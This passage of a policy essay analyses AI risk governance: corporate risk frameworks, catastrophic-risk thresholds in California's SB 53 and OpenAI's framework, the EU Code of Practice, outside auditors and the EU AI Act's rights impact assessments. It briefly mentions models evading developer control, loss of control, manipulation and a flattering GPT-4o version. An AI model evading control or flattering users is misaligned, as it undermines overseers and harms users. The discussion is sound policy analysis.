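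The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds the same pattern in most AI governance frameworks, which name the things to protect and then let companies decide how to protect them. It cites research by Kenneth Bamberger suggesting that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. Other scholars reply that companies have most of the expertise and resources, so leaving the work to them is the only realistic strategy. The essay agrees that company expertise is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. I find this convincing, although public bodies can have the same problem. The Dutch benefits office also failed to act on what its own staff had written about struggling parents.

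In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise most work on AI risk management for focusing on protecting providers and deployers. They propose ranking harms by severity instead, using a public database of AI incidents and the judgements of people who label the incidents. They use ranks because nobody can put a reliable number on harms such as mental distress. This approach changes whose harm counts, but it would still miss slow harms that nobody reports.

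### One tool, two scores

Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that screens rental applications. The tool meets its accuracy target, but every year it rejects 1,000 people who would have paid their rent on time. Each of them spends an average of $1,500 on temporary housing and further applications. Few find out why they were turned down, and only one in 2,000 sues. A lawsuit costs the company $60,000.

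The company can expect half a lawsuit a year, at a cost of $30,000, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. On the three-by-three matrix used for the pavement tool, that is a possible (2) but minor (1) harm, which scores 2, or low. For the tenants, who together lose $1.5 million a year, the harm is likely (3) and serious (2), which scores 6, or high. Both scores are correct, and more careful analysis wouldn't bring them closer.

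Suppose a human check of every rejection would cost $450,000 a year and prevent all the wrongful ones. The check would save tenants more than three times its cost but save the company only $30,000. The table lists other pressures that might persuade the company to pay for it.

| Pressure on the company | Expected frequency per year | Cost each time | Expected cost per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
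| Individual lawsuits | 0.5 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Class action for all 1,000 tenants | 0.10 | $2 million | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Fine from a regulator | 0.05 | $5 million | $250,000 | $480,000 |
| News story that drives away landlords | 0.05 | $3 million | $150,000 | $630,000 |

The check pays for itself only once the company also faces a possible fine. Even with all four pressures, the company's expected cost is 42% of what the tenants lose, so it would still reject a $1 million safeguard that saved the tenants $1.5 million. The matrix is even less sensitive to these pressures. It rates a 5% chance of a ruinous fine as rare (1) but grave (3), which gives a score of 3, or medium.

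The company could also reduce its own risk without helping tenants. If it added a class-action waiver to the application form and the courts upheld it, the total would fall to $430,000 and the human check would no longer be worth paying for. Telling rejected applicants less about the tool would have a similar effect. Liability therefore works best when the people harmed can find out what happened to them, and in most cases so far they couldn't.

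### AI risks in annual reports

Companies listed in the United States must describe material risks to their business in an annual filing, Form 10-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, reported AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Its later count, in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the share at 83%. The group's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) shows that large European companies have also reported AI risks more often since 2023.

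Reputational risk was the most common category in the 2025 count, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Within the reputational category, 45 companies cited AI projects that disappoint or fit badly into the business, 42 cited mistakes in tools that customers use, and 24 cited mishandling of private data. The order depends partly on how researchers define the categories. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) also analysed 10-K filings and, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, found that legal and competitive risks came first.

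Companies do mention harm to people in these filings, but usually as a cause of litigation or reputational damage. The number of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year, according to Stanford Law School, which attributes the growth to the prospect of litigation. Vien (2025) lists bias and fairness among the reputational risks that companies named. Brian Campbell of The Conference Board describes reputational damage as the result of a single lapse, such as a biased decision, that spreads quickly and angers customers. Harms that build gradually, such as a feed narrowing over months or a doctor searching less carefully over time, may never produce an identifiable lapse.

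The filings are written for investors, and The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk disclosures "inherently defensive", so it would be unfair to conclude from them that companies care only about themselves. A company may have studied the effects on its customers in another document. But the filings show which risks a board is likely to see in financial terms, and few directors could easily add the risks the filings leave out, since only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in AI by 2025.

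### What counts as catastrophic

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, also write safety frameworks that set out which dangers the developers test for and which results would make them add safeguards or stop. These frameworks address harm to the public, so they avoid the main fault of an ordinary corporate risk register, but they cover only very large harms.

California has made such frameworks compulsory. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish a framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. About five to eight companies fall under it, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

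California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives a much narrower definition, in which the $1 billion must be in property damage or loss, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these as giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of its developer or user. The Forum presents these acts as alternatives to the 50 casualties, but the Assembly's analysis makes them a further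 condition.

OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
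3. The harm could reach the severe level.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The damage is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It acts when tests show that a model has reached one of these thresholds, not directly on the number of likely casualties. A model that could help a novice create a known biological threat is rated High, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

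In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so the criteria may change.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Developers define their own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable, and the Code sets no threshold for harm in deaths or dollars. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

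| Document | Size of harm | Does it have to happen at once? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, in a single incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not necessarily, but it must be immediate or impossible to put right |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | No |

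As written, the EU Code gives developers the most scope to consider slow harms and harms to rights, but much depends on which further risks they identify. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework addresses only the four compulsory risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Manipulation leaves and returns

Harmful manipulation comes closest to the harms in the earlier cases, and OpenAI's treatment of it shows how a law can add to a company's own framework. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer handle mass manipulation through the Preparedness Framework. It would instead use its terms of service to restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitor how people used its models after release. A year later, the governance framework covered manipulation again because the EU Code requires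 it.

When manipulation came back, OpenAI gave it no tiers and described its approach as "exploratory", though it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks. The company argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, since the same text can be harmless in one place and part of a fraud in another. But OpenAI's examples are campaigns to sway elections and public opinion. Staff who monitor for campaigns could easily miss a person who slowly comes to rely on a chatbot for every decision, because that person isn't the target of a campaign.

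### Harms outside the thresholds

Most of the harms in the earlier cases would fall outside both SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework, often for several reasons at once.

| Harm | Why SB 53 would not cover it | Why OpenAI's framework would not track it |
|---|---|---|
| Debts after selection by a welfare risk score | No frontier model and no single incident | No advanced capability, and losses far below the threshold |
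| Higher prices from pricing software | Losses spread over millions of purchases, with no damage to property | No tracked capability, and refunds are possible |
| Doctors' loss of unaided skill | No frontier model, and each missed growth is a separate event | Gradual, and perhaps reversible |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | A frontier model, but no listed act and no single incident | No capability test follows it closely, and companion chatbots existed before 2021 |

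Some harms could exceed a numerical threshold and still fall outside the definition it belongs to. A pricing program that overcharged 10 million households by $10 a month would cost them $1.2 billion a year, which is more than SB 53's threshold, but it would damage no property. If long-term use of a chatbot contributed to the deaths of two in every million users each year, a billion users would mean 2,000 deaths. That is enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework and is 40 times SB 53's threshold for deaths, but each death would be a separate incident. It is arguable whether these deaths would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion, because nobody can reverse a death but the company could change the model once it recognised the pattern.

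Frameworks based on capability levels can also miss harms, because a model can become worse for its users without becoming more capable. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, didn't need to be any better at biology or hacking than the version it replaced, so a test of dangerous capabilities wouldn't be expected to detect the problem.

The EU Code covers some of these harms after release by requiring signatories to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's mental health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But slow harms, like those of polyp-detection software, are unlikely to show up in incident reports.

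### The case for high thresholds

The best argument for these thresholds is that attention is limited and some harms are irreversible. Amsterdam could switch off Smart Check and go back to its caseworkers, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. OpenAI gives this reason for its high bar and adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The UN Guiding Principles partly support this reasoning because they also put grave and irreversible harms first. But they expect a company to deal with the worst harms first and then the lesser ones, whereas a company using a threshold may have no duty to address harms that fall below it.

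OpenAI tests new models for emotional reliance and has promised to treat problems with behaviour as a reason to block a launch. However, while it has stated publicly, before testing, what level of cybersecurity capability would halt development, it has given no comparable level for emotional reliance.

A second defence is that measuring harm in money and casualties lets legislators compare very different disasters on one scale. That is useful, and a definition as vague as "serious social harm" would be hard to enforce. But money gives more weight to people who have more of it, much as the American care-management score did when it used cost as a proxy for medical need. Cyberattacks that destroyed $1 billion of equipment would count under SB 53, but wrongly refusing flats to a million people would not, because they would not have lost property they owned.

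Defenders also point out that other laws protect rights, including laws on discrimination and data protection. They argue that frontier rules therefore needn't cover everything, and that the organisation using a model should assess its particular use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly recommends making deployers responsible for the risks of their own uses rather than for systemic risks. This division makes sense for a benefits office, which knows its rules for reclaiming money far better than any model developer could. It works less well for ChatGPT, because OpenAI both develops the model and runs the service, and only OpenAI has the records needed to study how its users change over a year. Many of the other laws also depend on complaints, which the rejected tenants are unlikely to make.

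Some practices in the frameworks would be just as valuable for slower harms. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what a model can do. In some cases where it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had, even without direct evidence. It also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. TikTok's "Medium" rating came with no such conditions. A company could also write them for emotional dependence, for example by stating that it will reconsider a feature if average dependence among new users rises by 0.1 points within three months.

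### Outside auditors

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether they have met their own standards. Six American companies have now agreed to let outsiders check some of this work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported in December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

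The voluntary commitments come from an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and prevent them from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The plans will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

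An auditor with access to usage records could also check whether people who have used a chatbot for a year are worse off than new users, or whether the recommendation software on Meta's platforms narrows what teenagers see. The announced terms don't mention either task. "Model safety" is broad enough to include the first, but the companies will hire the auditors and could define the term more narrowly in the contract.

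## The EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require many public bodies in the EU to assess how certain AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. It falls on the organisation that uses the system and covers ordinary tools such as a benefits office's risk score, whereas developers' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. Other articles require the provider to look for harm before and after the system goes on sale. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

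### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants and judging whether people are creditworthy. Products such as medical devices can also be classed as high-risk under a separate provision.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

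- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Dutch childcare model seems to fit the fourth condition, because it only chose files for an official to check. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The Dutch office could have argued that the model scored applications rather than people, but this argument would probably have failed because the model predicted errors from facts about the applicants, including their citizenship.

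The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, reduced the information that providers must enter in the EU's database about exempted systems. It kept the duty to register them, so a provider that wrongly claims the exemption will still leave a record.

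### What the provider has to foresee

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, test the system against metrics chosen beforehand, and judge whether the residual risk is "acceptable".

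The duty therefore extends to systems that work correctly. How far it extends depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable, and the Act defines foreseeable misuse but not foreseeable risk. Published research should affect what counts as foreseeable. In 2011 a vendor might have claimed not to know about feedback loops in police data, but that claim would be hard to defend after the Oakland simulations of 2016.

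However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. It would cover the American care-management score, because the developer could change what the software predicted. The Dutch repayment rules would fall largely outside it, because no change to the model could have stopped the office from reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, although a careful provider could have put a warning in the instructions.

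Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also address any remaining loops with suitable safeguards.

Laws rarely name an emergent harm this precisely, but the rule has gaps. It isn't clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months and releases the result as a new version, though the loop works the same way as in a system that learns continuously. The rule also applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes those behind two of the clearest loops in the earlier cases, patrol forecasts and video feeds.

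The Digital Omnibus makes it easier to look for such loops. Data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which makes it hard to test a system for ethnic bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, with particular mention of cases where outputs influence later inputs. A benefits office could now compare how often it wrongly flags people of different ethnic origins if other data wouldn't suffice, but Article 4a doesn't require it to.

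### Who has to assess the effects on rights

Article 27 makes deployers responsible for the assessment because they know how they will use the system and on whom. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use a high-risk system from Annex III for anything except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

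This leaves out a lot. The table applies the text to the earlier cases as if each system had gone into use in the EU after December 2027. Some entries depend on interpretation, and a court could decide them differently.

| System | On the high-risk list in Annex III? | Would its user owe the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model, Smart Check | Yes | Yes |
| Care-management score | Yes, if a public authority uses it to decide who gets care | Yes, in that case |
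| CV screening | Yes | Only if the employer is a public body or provides public services |
| Patrol forecasts for squares on a map | Probably not, because the listed police uses concern individuals | No |
| Polyp-detection software | No, it is high-risk as a medical device | No |
| Video feed, general chatbot | No | No |
| Software that sets petrol prices or rents | No | No |

Other rules apply to some of the systems in the lower rows, such as the Digital Services Act for TikTok and the Code of Practice for the models behind chatbots. No comparable rule requires anyone to assess pricing software before use. Even in the hiring case, each employer would assess its own use, so none of the assessments would show that every employer rejects the same applicant.

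The deployer must do the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one the provider carried out. This saves work, but a reused assessment could miss serious harms if two offices use the same model under different rules. An assessment from a city that phones people about missing signatures would be little help in judging the harm done by an office that reclaims their whole benefit for the same mistake.

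The deployer must update the assessment if it later "considers" that something in it has changed or is out of date. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) treats assessment as something to repeat during a system's life, which is a more demanding standard. Article 27 has no fixed interval for a review, and a deployer that never looks for a harm that develops slowly may sincerely consider that nothing has changed.

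After finishing the assessment, the deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, and submits the completed form. The deployer doesn't need the authority's permission to use the system.

### The childcare model and the six elements

Article 27 requires the assessment to cover six elements. The table shows two sets of answers that an official at the Dutch benefits office could give for the 2013 model. Every answer that makes the model look harmless is true, or close enough that a busy reviewer would accept it.

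| Element | A harmless answer | An answer that exposes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | Staff check the 100 highest-scoring applications | Staff check them, and may reclaim the full benefit for a small mistake |
| (b) How long and how often it will use it | Every month, with no end date | The same, or 1,200 checks a year |
| (c) The groups likely to be affected | Parents who apply for childcare benefit | Above all low-income parents, who receive the most, and non-citizens, who get higher scores |
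| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | A check may delay a payment | A family that underpays by €100 may owe €20,160 |
| (e) Human oversight | An official reviews every selected file | The official can't see why the model selected it |
| (f) What happens if the risks materialise | Parents can object and go to court | The office will let parents correct mistakes and repay in instalments |

Element (d) matters most because it requires the deployer to name specific harms to specific groups. A complete answer would have exposed the debts before launch. But an official who thinks the system ends where the human check begins can, in good faith, list only a short delay as the harm. The answer to (d) therefore depends heavily on how far the official follows the file when answering (a).

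Element (b) helps estimate the size of the harm but could never have exposed it. Element (e) could have made things worse by making the officials' review look like a safeguard, when it was the point at which they applied the all-or-nothing rule and a score turned into a debt. Element (f) would have helped only if somebody had already identified the debts, because people don't plan for harms they haven't listed. The right-hand answer to (f) also describes a policy the office didn't have, so managers could have written it truthfully only by changing how they treated parents.

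The wording of (d) creates another problem. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that the deployer must assess "risks of harm", so the Act addresses rights only indirectly, through the harm that may follow. The paper argues that a system can also affect a right directly. The childcare model did this when it gave non-citizens higher scores, and an official looking only for harm could leave that out of the assessment.

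Adding one question to the form could close most of these gaps: what is the worst that can happen to someone after the system makes a correct prediction about them? The benefits office could have answered it from its own files, though it might not have done so for a project it built and launched over a long weekend.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Where relevant, providers must also study how a system interacts with other AI systems. This is one of the few places where the Act touches on harms that systems cause in combination. Deployers must monitor their own use of a system and tell the provider about risks.

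Providers monitor a system mainly to check that it still complies with the Act, which is narrower than finding out how it affects people. A provider could track accuracy for years without learning what happened to families after a check. The Digital Omnibus also replaced the planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt monitoring to their product, but it will make plans harder to compare.

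Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The definition of a serious incident is wider than in many product safety laws. It includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". According to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*, the reports are meant to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns.

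Under this definition, unlawful discrimination by the childcare model would have been a reportable incident, even if nobody had lost money. But somebody has to recognise a breach before it can be reported. The Dutch tax authority told the data protection authority in writing that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, so it probably would not have reported itself for using nationality. Slow harms, such as those from polyp-detection software, are also unlikely to appear in these reports because each case looks too ordinary.

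Article 82, a less familiar provision, covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds such a system, it must require the company or public body responsible to remove the risk. But the authority needs evidence of the harm to use this power, and self-reporting may not provide it.

### The delay and the draft template

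Deployers were originally due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus in June of that year by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. High-risk systems in products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers agreed to the delay because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities.

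A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.) This is practical for manufacturers, who would otherwise have to recertify old products, but a design change is the wrong trigger for addressing emergent harm. Such harm can grow for years while the design stays the same, because the people around the system change.

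On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to fill in, and a draft notice explaining who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form follows the structure of Article 27 and guides deployers with questions. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the form. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the final version will also become an automated online tool.

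A large advantage of a compulsory common form is that it could make assessments easier to audit later. Researchers who audited old environmental assessments struggled with forecasts in many different formats. If thousands of deployers answer the same questions, an auditor could compare their answers with what happened, provided that the form requires checkable predictions.

The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December. This should show whether officials understand the questions and how long the form takes, but not whether the form helps them identify harms, because nobody yet knows what those systems will do. The Commission could add a cheap second test by giving testers the facts that the Dutch office had in April 2013, with the names removed, and counting how many mention the debts under (d). Some testers would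 recognise the case, so a less famous one would be better.

### Rating each right separately

Once the deployer has listed the harms, it still has to judge how serious they are, and the six elements include no method for this. The most developed proposal comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. He led the working group behind a Catalan assessment model, according to APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority. In October 2026, the authority released free software that rates four indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

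Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out the method for researchers who apply for EU funding. It is advice and not official EU guidance, though he describes it as aligned with the Act. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains the four factors. The method works roughly like this:

1. List the rights that the system could affect. The note gives examples for 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
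2. For each right, judge how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach. Together these give the likelihood.
3. Judge how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right. Together these give the severity.
4. Combine likelihood and severity into one of four levels for that right: low, medium, high or very high.
5. Choose safeguards for each right and rate it again.

The assessor doesn't turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights. The invented ratings below, for the childcare model, show why this matters. The two columns differ only in how far the assessor traces what happens to a file after the model selects it.

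| Right | Up to the official's check | Up to the repayment demand |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | Medium | Medium |
| Equal treatment | High | High |
| Social security and assistance | Low | Very high |
| An effective remedy in court | Low | High |

If we counted low as 1 and very high as 4, the first column would average 1.75, or about medium, which would hide the high rating for equal treatment. The second column would average 3, or high, so the worst harm would look no worse than the discrimination. Averaging would also let an office offset harm to one right with excellent protection of another, so good data security could make up for a family losing its home. TikTok's single "Medium" for several different harms has much the same fault.

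But the difference between the columns is larger than any effect of averaging. Mantelero's method keeps a serious finding from being diluted, but only if the assessor makes that finding. The rating also depends on which group the assessor considers. The office checked only 100 files a month, a small fraction of all families who claimed, so an assessor could rate the reach of the harm as low. But the repayment rule threatened nearly every selected family with a small mistake in its paperwork.

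### How it differs from a data protection assessment

Article 27 overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already requires organisations in the EU to assess the impact of risky uses of personal data. In principle the GDPR assessment covers all of people's rights and freedoms, but Mantelero found that in practice assessors pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. They also tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about the other rights.

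An assessor trained to ask whether an office needs each piece of data, keeps it secure and deletes it on time could rate the €20,000 benefit filter highly, because the filter uses a single number that the office needs anyway. The assessor could miss the filter's effect on poor families because that effect isn't a problem with the data.

The Digital Omnibus lets deployers copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into the fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them. This is sensible for the description of the system, but reusing the analysis of harm could carry over the habit that Mantelero criticises. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, has been developing its own common template for data protection assessments, so many deployers will probably fill in the two forms together.

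The older data protection impact assessment is stronger in one respect. If it shows that a high risk would remain after safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing begins, and the authority can forbid the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act only requires the organisation to notify the market surveillance authority of its results. A benefits office could report a very high risk to the right to social assistance and launch its system the next day, unless that authority intervened or another law stopped it.

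### What is lost when rights become risks

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski objects to risk regulation as a whole. She argues that it tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom considers whether they should. It handles measurable problems best and struggles with harms to things like dignity. It can also present political choices as technical ones, and it usually doesn't compensate people who are harmed.

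Article 27 fits much of this description. Its six elements cover how the deployer will use the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, but not why the deployer needs the system. Amsterdam's Participation Council had objected on that ground. The Act's language of "acceptable" residual risk is also hard to apply to rights, a difficulty Mantelero raises in his 2024 article. A one-in-a-million risk of an accident may be acceptable, but a rule that treats people worse because of their nationality needs a legal justification even if its effects are mild, and a "low" risk rating doesn't provide one.

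Kaminski's critics can reply that rights on their own did little for the Dutch parents, who already had rights to equal treatment and appeal. For years the courts sided with the tax authority anyway. An assessment can protect people who don't know that a model has scored them, or who can't afford a lawyer. The Act also leaves discrimination and data protection law in place, and adds a duty to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them and a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. These are good reasons to have assessments, but they don't justify leaving out the question of whether to use the system, which a form could easily include.

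Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that risk management assumes people can identify harms in advance. With complex AI systems, especially generative AI, she says they often can't, so rules based on risk will miss harms that nobody could have foreseen.

Howell is right that no list of harms under element (d) can include one that nobody can conceive of. But the Act doesn't rely on that list alone. Providers have to monitor their systems and revise their risk analysis, and Article 82 lets an authority act on a harm that no one predicted. Howell could answer that these later duties are the weakest part of the process, since the deployer decides when its assessment is out of date and the provider decides what to report. That would be a reason to improve monitoring rather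 than to give up on assessment. Her objection also has little force against the childcare model, whose worst consequence was recorded in the office's own files.

Human rights and consumer organisations accept the assessment in principle but want it strengthened. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, calls for assessments that involve the people affected from the start, are published, are reviewed by well-resourced authorities and can halt a deployment. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for meaningful public consultation on the template. The Commission has now opened a consultation. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for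 Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

The text of the Act gives these groups grounds for complaint. Its preamble says only that deployers "could" involve affected people. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of certain duties. These include the deployer's general obligations but not Article 27, which requires the assessment, so any penalty for skipping it depends on national law.

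The strongest argument against giving a panel of benefit recipients the power to halt deployments is that it isn't elected and may not speak for other recipients or for taxpayers. Its members can describe what a sudden debt does to a family better than any official, but an elected council has a better claim to decide whether a city should profile its residents. A compromise would be to require the deployer to answer the panel's objections in writing and let an elected body or an outside authority make the final decision. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the Participation Council's letter before the city council in 2022, a year before councillors learned of the project.

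In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She considers the changes in the Digital Omnibus more cosmetic than real, because the EU postponed the burden without fixing it.

Research by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, gives her case some unexpected support. The agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. It concludes that assessment needs to become more effective. But if officials don't know how to do the work, a legal duty may mostly produce forms with bland answers, at real cost to small towns and companies. The extra 16 months will help only if the Commission and national authorities use them to train people.

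The useful part of the assessment can be inexpensive. Finding the debts in the Dutch office's old files would have taken one official perhaps a week. Much of the cost that Raposo objects to comes from the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and conformity checks. Lawmakers could lighten some of those requirements and still insist on this kind of file review.
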